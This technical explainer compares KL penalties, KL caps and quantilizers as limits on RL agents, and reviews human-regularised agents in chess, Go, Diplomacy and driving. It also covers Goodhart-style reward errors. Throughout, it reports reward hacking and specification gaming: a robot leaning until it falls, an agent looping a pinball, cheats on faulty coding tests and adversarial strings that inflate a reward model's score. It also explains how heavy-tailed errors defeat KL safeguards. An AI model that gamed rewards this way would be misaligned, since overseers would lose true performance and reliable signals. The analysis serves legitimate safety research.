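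A KL penalty and a cap on KL divergence behave very differently when the reward contains an error. Suppose a faulty reward pays a bonus for an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the default policy, and is otherwise the same for all the agent's options. With a penalty coefficient of β = 1, a bonus of 10 raises the event's probability to 2.2%, a bonus of 15 to 77% and a bonus of 20 to 99.8%. The penalty keeps the event fairly rare until the bonus approaches 13.8, but a few more units of reward make it almost certain. Under a cap of 1 nat, the probability is 9.5% for all three bonuses.

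It is also 9.5% for a bonus of 0.001. Divergence below the cap is not penalised, so an agent that optimises perfectly will diverge right up to the cap for any gain, however slight. A penalty therefore protects better against small errors, and a cap against large ones. A designer can use both, so that the agent must stay within the cap and is also penalised for each nat of divergence.

Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on a penalised agent as dividing β by ten, but it doesn't change a capped agent's best policy. A cap is therefore easier to reuse with a different reward function.

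A cap on average divergence still lets the agent diverge sharply from the default policy in a few situations. With an average of 1 nat, it could choose a one-in-a-million action under the default with certainty in 7% of situations and copy the default in the rest. Capping divergence in each situation separately would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from making a large, useful change in the few situations that call for one.

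*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that in practice an explicit penalty often achieves little more than stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. In the experiments it cites, agents trained with the penalty earned more proxy reward than agents stopped at the same divergence, but no more true reward.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a different way to limit departure from the default, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a person might take, by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. A 10% quantilizer samples from the default's best tenth. At 100% it imitates the default, and as the fraction shrinks toward zero it approaches always choosing the best action the default could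 take.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction f of the default policy's actions makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the default. The same bound holds for any event, so a 10% quantilizer raises the probability of a one-in-a-million accident to at most ten in a million. If the cut-off doesn't fall in the middle of a tie, every action the quantilizer can take is exactly 1/f times as likely as under the default. Its KL divergence from the default is then ln(1/f), so it can be compared directly with a KL-penalised agent at the same divergence.

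| KL divergence | Fraction sampled | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million event, quantilizer | Highest chance, any policy at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 90% | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 37% | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | 0.0045% | 2.2% | 76% |

At 1 nat, the quantilizer's limit is about 35,000 times lower than the limit from KL divergence alone. KL divergence averages the log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, so a policy can make one action far more likely and still keep the average low by changing almost nothing else. Quantilization limits how much more likely any single action can become.

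*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the resulting guarantee about reward. If true reward equals proxy reward minus a hidden cost, and the default's hidden cost averages at most k, then the quantilizer's hidden cost averages at most k/f. For example, if ordinary drivers cause an average hidden cost of 0.1 per trip, a 10% quantilizer (f = 0.1) causes an average of at most 1 per trip. Taylor proved that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee in this setting.

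The proof assumes that hidden effects are harmful or have a limited upside. If behaviour could also have unlimited hidden benefits, a quantilizer might do badly by taking some very beneficial action less often than the default does. Carey shows that in that case only exact imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

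Carey also tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true reward depended on how long it stayed up and how far it moved. The reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimising agents on all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and in a task with a car between two hills. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

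Some commentators call a KL penalty a more elegant form of quantilization, which is true in an important special case. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, the penalised optimum approaches the default policy restricted to passing answers. This is a quantilizer whose fraction f is the default's pass rate. With any reward of known range R, the penalised optimum makes an answer at most exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the default, just as a quantilizer makes it at most 1/f times as likely.

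A KL penalty stops resembling a quantilizer when some rewards are far too high. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so an action that scores a million points too many gets no more probability than one that barely makes the top tenth. Under a KL penalty, the action's probability rises with the size of the error. If the default blocks the on-ramp 1% of the time, a 10% quantilizer blocks it at most 10% of the time, whatever the reward. With β = 1 and a bonus of 10 for blocking, the penalised agent blocks it 99.6% of the time. Heavy-tailed rewards make this difference larger.

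π* earns the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, while a quantilizer earns the most for a given limit on how much any action's probability may rise. A designer who trusts the size of the reward and wants fluent text or efficient learning has reason to prefer the penalty, but one who fears rare disasters would want the quantilizer's limit.

A quantilizer is also easy to approximate without training. A LessWrong discussion, *explained simply quantilizers*, suggests drawing N samples from the default and keeping the best. The chosen sample can belong to E only if at least one of the N does, so E is at most N times as likely as under the default. For ten samples without ties, the KL divergence from the default is about 1.4 nats.

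Long tasks weaken quantilization as well. If an agent chooses from the top tenth of the default's actions at each of ten decisions, a sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the default. If the agent instead chooses once from the top tenth of complete sequences, the factor is at most ten, but the designer must then find good complete sequences among the default's samples. Taylor noted that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

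### Which reward errors the penalised score covers

The KL penalty does have a guarantee against reward errors of its own. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the penalised objective as a game. The agent chooses a policy, then an imagined opponent lowers some rewards and raises others, within a limit set by the default and β. Let Δ(a) be the amount subtracted from the reward of action a. In each situation the opponent must satisfy

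Σₐ π0(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For every change within this limit, the agent's expected reward after the change is at least its penalised score, E[r] − β · KL(π‖π0). If Δ is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, the penalised score is a lower bound on the expected true reward. This holds for any policy, including a badly trained one.

The limit permits a large overstatement on a rare action if the proxy understates other actions enough to make up for it. In the on-ramp example, with a 1% default chance of stopping and β = 1, the guarantee covers a proxy that overstates stopping by 3 if it also understates merging by at least 0.21. It never covers an overstatement of 5, because 0.01 · e⁵ is about 1.5, which already exceeds the limit. The largest overstatement allowed for an action with default probability p is β ln(1/p). With β = 1, this is 4.6 for stopping and 13.8 for an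 action with a one-in-a-million default probability.

The worst change in rewards for a given policy is Δ(a) = β ln(π(a)/π0(a)). It lowers the reward for actions the agent takes more often than the default policy and raises it for the others. At the optimal policy, this change makes all actions equally good. In Todorov's coin problem, the reward for heads goes from −1 to −0.38 and for tails from 0 to −0.38, so the controller gains nothing by changing the coin's bias. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world where an agent earned 5 points for collecting a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. A stronger penalty protected the agent against larger reward changes but lowered its penalised score.

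This guarantee can hold even when the agent does worse than the default. The condition on Δ implies that, on average under the default, the proxy does not overstate the true reward and may understate it. The default's true reward can then be higher than both its proxy reward and the agent's penalised score. A designer concerned about reward hacking needs a comparison with the default's true reward.

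To get one, suppose that the proxy is right on average under the default, with an error e(a) for each action, and define

c = β ln( Σₐ π0(a) · exp(e(a)/β) ).

The agent's true reward is then at least its penalised score minus c. If the penalised score exceeds the default's average reward by more than c, the agent must do better than the default. This would rule out reward hacking, but calculating c requires knowing the error on every action the default might take, including very rare ones. A large error on a one-in-a-million action can dominate the sum, and a million samples may well not include that action.

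### Why the optimum can settle on a few behaviours

An agent can stay within a small KL divergence of the default policy and still lose most of the default's variety. A model that could give many good answers then gives nearly the same one each time, which researchers call mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that the optimal policy is often concentrated on a few answers, so even perfect training can produce the collapse. Many researchers instead blame the order of the two policies in the KL term.

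One cause is the exponential in π*, which turns small reward gaps into large differences in probability. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives β = 0.001 as an example of a low setting. At that value, if one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 22,000.

The penalty also preserves the default's relative odds among answers with equal rewards, so rare valid answers stay rare relative to common ones. Suppose that a default solves a problem by three valid methods, with probabilities of 30%, 3% and 0.3%, and fails otherwise. With a pass/fail reward and a low β, the trained model uses them about 90%, 9% and 0.9% of the time. Reducing β further does not change the ratios between them. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that language models trained to reason neglect rare but correct solutions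 even though those solutions earn reward.

The KL penalty does little here to stop the model from collapsing onto a single method. A model that keeps all three methods in their old proportions has a divergence of 1.1 nats from the default, while one that uses only the most common method has a divergence of 1.2 nats. If people sometimes choose a slower method because it is safer, a difference this small won't preserve that habit in the model.

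*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and an entropy bonus partly to avoid mode collapse. With a positive β and finite rewards, the optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every behaviour that the default policy does. But this guarantees little variety, because a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion is missing for most practical purposes.

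Ordinary training also pushes an agent toward mode collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that maximises expected reward without a KL term. The update to each outcome is proportional to its current probability, so training increasingly favours the more common of two equally good outcomes. A KL penalty counteracts this, but designers have to tune it carefully. At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, equally rewarded outcomes have the same relative probabilities as under the default policy, but training may stop well before reaching that optimum.

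GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that raises the reward of good but rare answers. Two answers have equal probability under π* when r(a) − r(b) = β ln(π0(b)/π0(a)), so the method adds enough reward to make all high-scoring answers equally probable. In experiments with language models and models that design molecules, the correction increased variety without reducing quality. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by how often the agent produces it.

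Both corrections depend on the reward correctly identifying good answers. In the earlier coding example, cheats stayed at 1% of passing answers because the default cheated a hundred times less often than it solved the task honestly. If a designer made an honest solution and a cheat equally likely because both passed, the model would cheat half the time. The default's bias against rare answers reduces useful variety, but when a faulty test gives cheats full marks, only that bias in the objective still favours honest work.

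## Games and driving: agents that improve while staying human-like

The best evidence that an agent can outperform its default policy and still behave much like people comes from board games and simulated driving, where the default is trained to imitate human players or drivers. Researchers can measure improvement by the score, and human-likeness by comparing the agent's choices with recorded human ones. In a game such as chess, the designer wants the agent to win, so the proxy reward is the true reward. The results are therefore good evidence about whether a penalty preserves human habits while an agent improves, but weak evidence about what happens when the reward is wrong.

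### Search in chess and Go

A clone of strong chess players tends to play worse than the people it imitates. One likely reason is that strong players look ahead, while the clone predicts a move from the current position. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added look-ahead to clones of human players using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

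Q(a) + c · π0(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the move's estimated value, π0(a) is its probability under the clone, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The second term favours moves that people often play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The program then chooses moves in proportion to how often it explored them. The result approximately maximises expected value minus a KL penalty toward the clone. A large c keeps the program close to the clone, and a small c lets the value estimates decide.

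For chess, the default policies were three existing networks called Maia, each trained on about 10 million online games between players of similar rating. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own network to imitate the moves in about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each program's top-ranked move matched the one a person played.

| Players predicted | Clone alone | Search, best setting of c | Search, smallest c tested |
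|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rating 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rating 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rating 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small, but the statistical error is only about 0.1 points. Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 85% of games against the clone while predicting human moves better than it did. The clone was an imperfect copy of the trusted policy, and adding penalised search brought its play closer to that of the people it was meant to copy. When the penalty was too weak, the programs became less human-like than the clone. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people.

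### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

Playing strangely doesn't stop a strong chess player from winning, but it may leave a Diplomacy player without allies. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they rely on shared conventions about who helps whom and how.

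In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play (games against copies of itself). In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, it scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent that relied on human data. A lone SearchBot did even worse against six DORAs, scoring 1.1%. Two separately trained DORAs also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%, apparently because each run had settled on its own conventions.

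Jacob and colleagues designed a search method called piKL-hedge for this kind of game. On each turn, a clone of human players proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a second network estimates how good each outcome would be. The program then simulates many rounds in which all seven players choose at once. After each round, it updates Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned against the others' choices so far. A player's next choice follows

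π(a) ∝ exp( [ Q(a) + β ln π0(a) ] / (κ + β) ),

where κ is a temperature that falls as the rounds continue. When κ reaches zero, the formula becomes π0(a) · exp(Q(a)/β), the same closed form as for a single penalised decision. The difference is that Q now depends on what the other players do, and they are adjusting too.

Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the final policy from the clone approaches a value no greater than D/β, where D is the largest possible reward. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so this bound is 10 nats per decision at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. These bounds are too loose to guarantee human-like play, so measurements are needed to check for it. The list of 30 candidates separately excludes very unusual actions, even when β is zero.

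At β = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and earned 1.4 times the clone's score against six copies of the clone. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the penalised agent averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for an unpenalised search agent and 7.9% for the clone.

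### Starting from human play or staying near it

A simpler approach is to start self-play from a policy cloned from human play and then train without a penalty. In their 2021 experiments, Bakhtin and colleagues found that a human start helped a great deal, but the benefit faded. One version kept using the frozen clone to propose actions during training. Its score against six SearchBots was 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When training also changed the proposals, the score was 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Freezing the proposals kept restricting the agent to human-like actions throughout training, so even the better version relied on more than a human start.

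In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept a KL penalty toward the frozen human clone throughout self-play. In a varied population of agents, the two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, scored 28% and 29%. An agent that only started from the human clone scored 15%, or 20% with frozen proposals, and DORA scored 13%.

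They also tracked how well each agent's policy predicted human moves in about 630 games that the clone had not trained on. The agent with a human start and no penalty drifted away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High, the version trained with the stronger penalties, kept its accuracy high while its score improved. The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because Diplodocus also used a different algorithm to find an equilibrium among the players during training. But the drift makes sense, because without a penalty the objective contains nothing about human play, so a human start affects only which self-play conventions the agent reaches.

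### Diplodocus against people

People differ in how closely they stick to common habits. DiL-piKL, the search method in Diplodocus, allows for this by having every player draw the penalty coefficient β at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in each simulated round. Players who draw a high β act much like the clone, and those who draw a low β mostly pursue their own score. When the search ends, Diplodocus chooses its actual move with β = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 to produce more human-like openings.

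That final penalty is very weak. As calculated earlier, an advantage of 13.8β makes up for odds of a million to one. At β = 0.1 the required advantage is 1.38, which is impossible because the maximum score is 1, but at β = 0.0001 it is only 0.0014. The penalty on Diplodocus's final choice therefore can't explain much of its compatibility with people. Much of that compatibility must come from its expectation that others will play like people, and from candidate actions it learned under stronger penalties.

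Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents against 62 people in a 200-game tournament. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that one player was a program, but not which one. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% over 50 games and ranked first by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. Diplodocus-Low, trained with a wider range of penalties, averaged 26% and ranked third. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

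Each Diplodocus agent's score had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that either is better than the best people. It does show that both can play at an expert level among people, where pure self-play did poorly. But an agent called BRBot, which trained against copies of the human clone with no penalty on its own actions, averaged 23%, within the statistical error of Diplodocus. A good model of other people may therefore be enough to play fairly well with them, even without a penalty for acting differently from them.

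### Driving with half an hour of human data

Driving is a closer test of the safety argument because its rewards usually omit much of what people want. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024), a simulated car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed cars that crashed or left the road, but the reward did not cover keeping a safe distance or following traffic rules. Cornelisse and Vinitsky wanted those habits to come from the human default.

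Human-regularised PPO trains driving agents by self-play with a KL penalty toward a default policy (PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). The default was trained by behavioural cloning on 200 nine-second traffic scenes, 30 minutes in total, recorded by Waymo's cars. On the training scenes, agents with and without the penalty both reached their goals about 93% of the time when one policy drove every car. The collision rate was 3.0% with the penalty and 4.0% without it.

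The penalty made much more difference in the replay test, where the policy controls one car while the others repeat the recorded movements of human drivers. The table gives results for 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

| Test | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drives every car | Clone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| | Self-play, no penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
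| | Self-play with penalty | 86.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Other cars replay recordings | Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| | Self-play, no penalty | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| | Self-play with penalty | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed human traffic and made driving more human-like. On the training scenes, the average distance from the recorded human path fell by about 60%, and the average speed error fell from 5.07 to 1.82. But the agents also picked up some of the clone's faults. The clone often left the road, and the penalised agents did so more often than the unpenalised ones.

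Cornelisse and Vinitsky put the default first in the divergence, KL(π0‖π), which changes what the penalty can prevent. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its probability on an action that the default takes one time in a million, and otherwise keeps the default's proportions. The penalty is about 0.11 nats in this order and 1.06 nats in the usual order. The 0.11 would hardly change if the default took the action a million times less often. This order therefore preserves common habits, such as keeping a distance from other cars, better than it prevents a rare and dangerous manoeuvre, and the earlier limits on rare events do not apply to it. Jacob and colleagues used this order implicitly in chess and Go and the usual order in Diplomacy. They found the exact form unimportant for their purposes, which did not include preventing rare disasters.

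### Larger driving experiments

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the same idea with 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. This time the reward also subtracted a point for colliding or leaving the road. They varied how much human driving data was used to train the default policy, and again tested the agents among replayed human traffic. A trip is fully successful if the agent reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

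| Human data for the default | Clone's successful trips | Agent's successful trips | Agent's at-fault collisions | Agent left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | – | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the penalty cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the overall success rate barely changed because the cars left the road more often. The crashes also became less severe. Without the penalty, about 50 of 213 at-fault crashes (23.3%) changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of 62 (2.0%) with it. The penalised cars drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Nothing in the reward favoured slower driving, so it evidently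 came from the default policy.

The clone behind these results completed only 37% of its trips successfully, so a default can be useful without being competent. Self-play taught the agents to reach their goals and avoid crashes, while the default affected how they drove. In some control tasks, however, a cloned default makes learning worse. The driving results also depended on training in varied scenes. With only ten scenes for self-play, agents with the 30-minute default caused collisions in 14% of tests, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes.

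The test scenes were new to the agent but not unusual, since they came from the same dataset as the training scenes. On the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault collision rate rose to 2.6% with the 30-minute default and 4.9% without a penalty. The replayed cars could not react to the agent, so some collisions were impossible to avoid, and the test could not show what trouble the agent's driving might have caused for real people.

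*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger default, a large traffic model that receives the whole scene as input, and made the agent's policy the first argument of the KL divergence. A benchmark scored realism by comparing simulated with recorded traffic on features such as speed and distance to other cars. Self-play scored 0.710 without a penalty, 0.716 with a penalty toward a simple clone and 0.741 with SPACeR.

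Chang and colleagues also tested the KL penalty separately from a reward for choosing actions that the default considers likely. Adding the KL penalty to the task reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding the likelihood reward lowered it to 0.69. The two sound almost the same, but they differ by the agent's entropy, H(π), which measures how varied its choices are:

E[ ln π0(a) ] = −KL(π‖π0) − H(π).

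Rewarding likelihood therefore also penalises variety. It pushes the agent toward the default's most common action, whereas the KL penalty trains it to match the whole distribution. Chang and colleagues saw entropy fall during training with the likelihood reward alone. With the KL penalty, they could remove the reward for reaching a destination without losing realism, as long as they kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

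### Human-like and acceptable behaviour

Human-likeness is an imperfect measure of whether people would accept an agent's behaviour. Chang and colleagues describe a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park, while the simulated car safely continued straight ahead. The benchmark gave the simulated car a low score for its use of the road. When sensor errors made a recorded car appear to crash or leave the road, the benchmark gave higher scores to agents that repeated the mistake. Cornelisse and colleagues found that a model that imitated 52 days of driving scored higher for realism than the penalised agents (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more than twice as many collisions.

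A similar gap appeared in Diplomacy, where three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in each. One judged Diplodocus-High the most human-like agent, but also the one they would least like to work with, because it seemed "very much in it for itself". All three chose a version of Diplodocus as their preferred partner, although they disagreed about which. Selfish play is acceptable in a board game, and a good model of human players should include it.

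In the driving experiments, human-like and acceptable behaviour overlapped partly because Cornelisse and colleagues imitated only the people driving Waymo's own cars, whom they describe as expert drivers. They excluded the surrounding traffic because its recordings were noisier and they had no assurance that those people drove well.

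## Reward errors large enough to outbid the penalty

In chess and Diplomacy, the game's score was what the designers wanted. Most rewards are less accurate, and in the on-ramp example an error of 5 units was enough to outbid a penalty of 4.6. To see when this can happen in general, write

proxy reward = true reward + error,

where a positive error means that the proxy overstates how good an output is. If the default policy produces an output with probability p, an agent that always produces it pays β ln(1/p). The penalty can therefore restrain the agent only if very large errors are also very rare under the default. How rare they need to be depends on the tail of the reward distribution.

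### Heavy and light tails

A quantity is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that under the default policy, one proxy reward exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, a light tail, and another exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of 1 or more, a heavy tail. The table gives the chance of exceeding x under the default and the KL divergence from the default of an agent whose reward always exceeds x.

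| Reward x | Chance, light tail | Divergence (nats) | Chance, heavy tail | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10⁴³ | 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 20.7 |

With the light tail, each extra unit of reward adds one nat of KL divergence, so the penalty exceeds the reward for any β above 1. With the heavy tail, multiplying the reward by ten adds only 6.9 nats, so a large enough reward exceeds the penalty at any fixed β. At β = 10, for example, the penalty for a reward of 1,000 is only 207.

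### High proxy reward at almost no divergence

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state this comparison as a theorem. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the default policy, then for any reward target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the default, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a divergence below the limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches the default's as the divergence shrinks, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the agent does no more good than the default. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

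The proof constructs the policy from a threshold t and a constant c smaller than t. Let p(t) be the default's chance of a reward above t. The new policy raises that chance to c/t by multiplying the probability of every output with reward above t by the same factor, and it scales down the probabilities of all other outputs by a common factor. The high-reward outputs each earn more than t and now occur c/t of the time, so for large t they add at least c to the expected reward.

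The KL divergence of this policy from the default is

(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / p(t) ] + (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / (1 − p(t)) ].

As t grows, 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1, so the second term vanishes. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/p(t)), because c/t is less than 1. For any positive number a, a heavy tail means that ln(1/p(t)) is eventually less than a·t, so the first term is eventually less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

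Here is the construction with c = 10 and the heavy tail from the first table.

| Threshold t | Default's chance of exceeding t | Agent's chance | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

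The gain is 15 instead of 10 because rewards above t average 1.5t in this example. A larger c gives a larger gain. Kwa and colleagues also illustrate a version that raises the chance of a reward above t to 1/t^0.8, so that as t increases, the expected reward grows without bound while the divergence still goes to zero. With the light tail, the same method's divergence does not approach zero. At c = 10, it is 9.7 nats for a threshold of 100 and 9.9 nats for a threshold of 1,000.

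The theorem covers language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, and these new probabilities determine the agent's probability for each token. By the chain rule, the per-token divergences add up to the figure in the table.

True reward can hardly change at such small divergences. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if a reward's tails under the default are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, its average can rise by at most a multiple of √KL. For a normally distributed true reward, the limit is the σ√(2·KL) given earlier, or 0.55 standard deviations in the second row of the table and 0.02 in the last. The same limit applies to a fall, so training has given the agent in the last row a high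 score but left its true reward almost unchanged. Because that agent is not much worse than the default, it may not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

A heavy tail also makes Z, the sum that rescales the probabilities, infinite at every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, so the exponential optimum that the earlier guarantees relied on does not exist.

### Light tails and independent errors

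Kwa and colleagues prove an opposite result for milder errors. Suppose the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent under the default, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the optimal policy's expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Suppose the true reward and the error are both normally distributed under the default policy. The optimal policy multiplies each output's default probability by exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor increases the divergence but leaves the distribution of true reward the same as if the designer had trained on it directly. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, the average true reward rises by 2, as it would without the error, but the divergence is 4 nats instead of 2.

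Independence is a demanding assumption because it requires the size and direction of the reward model's error to be unrelated to how good the output is. A reward model that overrates confident nonsense more than it overrates good answers violates this assumption, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models probably violate it too.

Even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward, selecting for high proxy scores can fail to keep raising true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The chance that an output scores above 10 because its true reward is above 10 is about one in 10²³. A mediocre output, with true reward between −1 and 1, scores above 10 through a large error about once in two million samples.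 Selecting for very high scores therefore selects mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because the better mediocre outputs pass the threshold more often. With either limit, the average stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without bound.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true reward and the error be jointly normal, with variances v and w and covariance k. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is about

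m · (v + k) / (v + w + 2k).

The true reward keeps rising with m if it varies more than the error does, because v + k is then positive. Since v + k is the covariance between the proxy and the true reward, a positive correlation between the two under the default policy is enough for this in the normal case. If v = 1, w = 4 and k = −1.5, the true reward falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit the threshold rises, but nobody would knowingly choose a proxy that is negatively correlated with the true reward.

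Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on the true reward. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the largest errors fall on the worst outputs. True reward is never negative and averages 1 under the default. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and outputs that score above 100 have an average true reward of only about 0.0001. An agent that always produced such outputs would diverge from the default by 9.2 nats, so a tight KL budget would still prevent most of the harm. A somewhat lighter tail makes the true reward fall faster in this example, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad output.

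### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. The small model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, a much more realistic default policy. Those scores were also close to normal. Light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed too, since otherwise the true reward would have to cancel the error's extreme values.

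But 16,000 samples reveal little about outputs that occur once in a billion, and the construction relies on outputs at least that rare to reach a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search, which repeatedly changed tokens in a string to raise Starling's score. The best string scored 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would diverge by

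0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats.

The paper gives the gain in reward as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.01905. The printed result matches 0.01 · (2.2377 + 0.3329), so the paper probably omitted the minus sign from an average score of −0.3329. With either figure, the gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.002. With the same 13.35 nats, an agent could instead give only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

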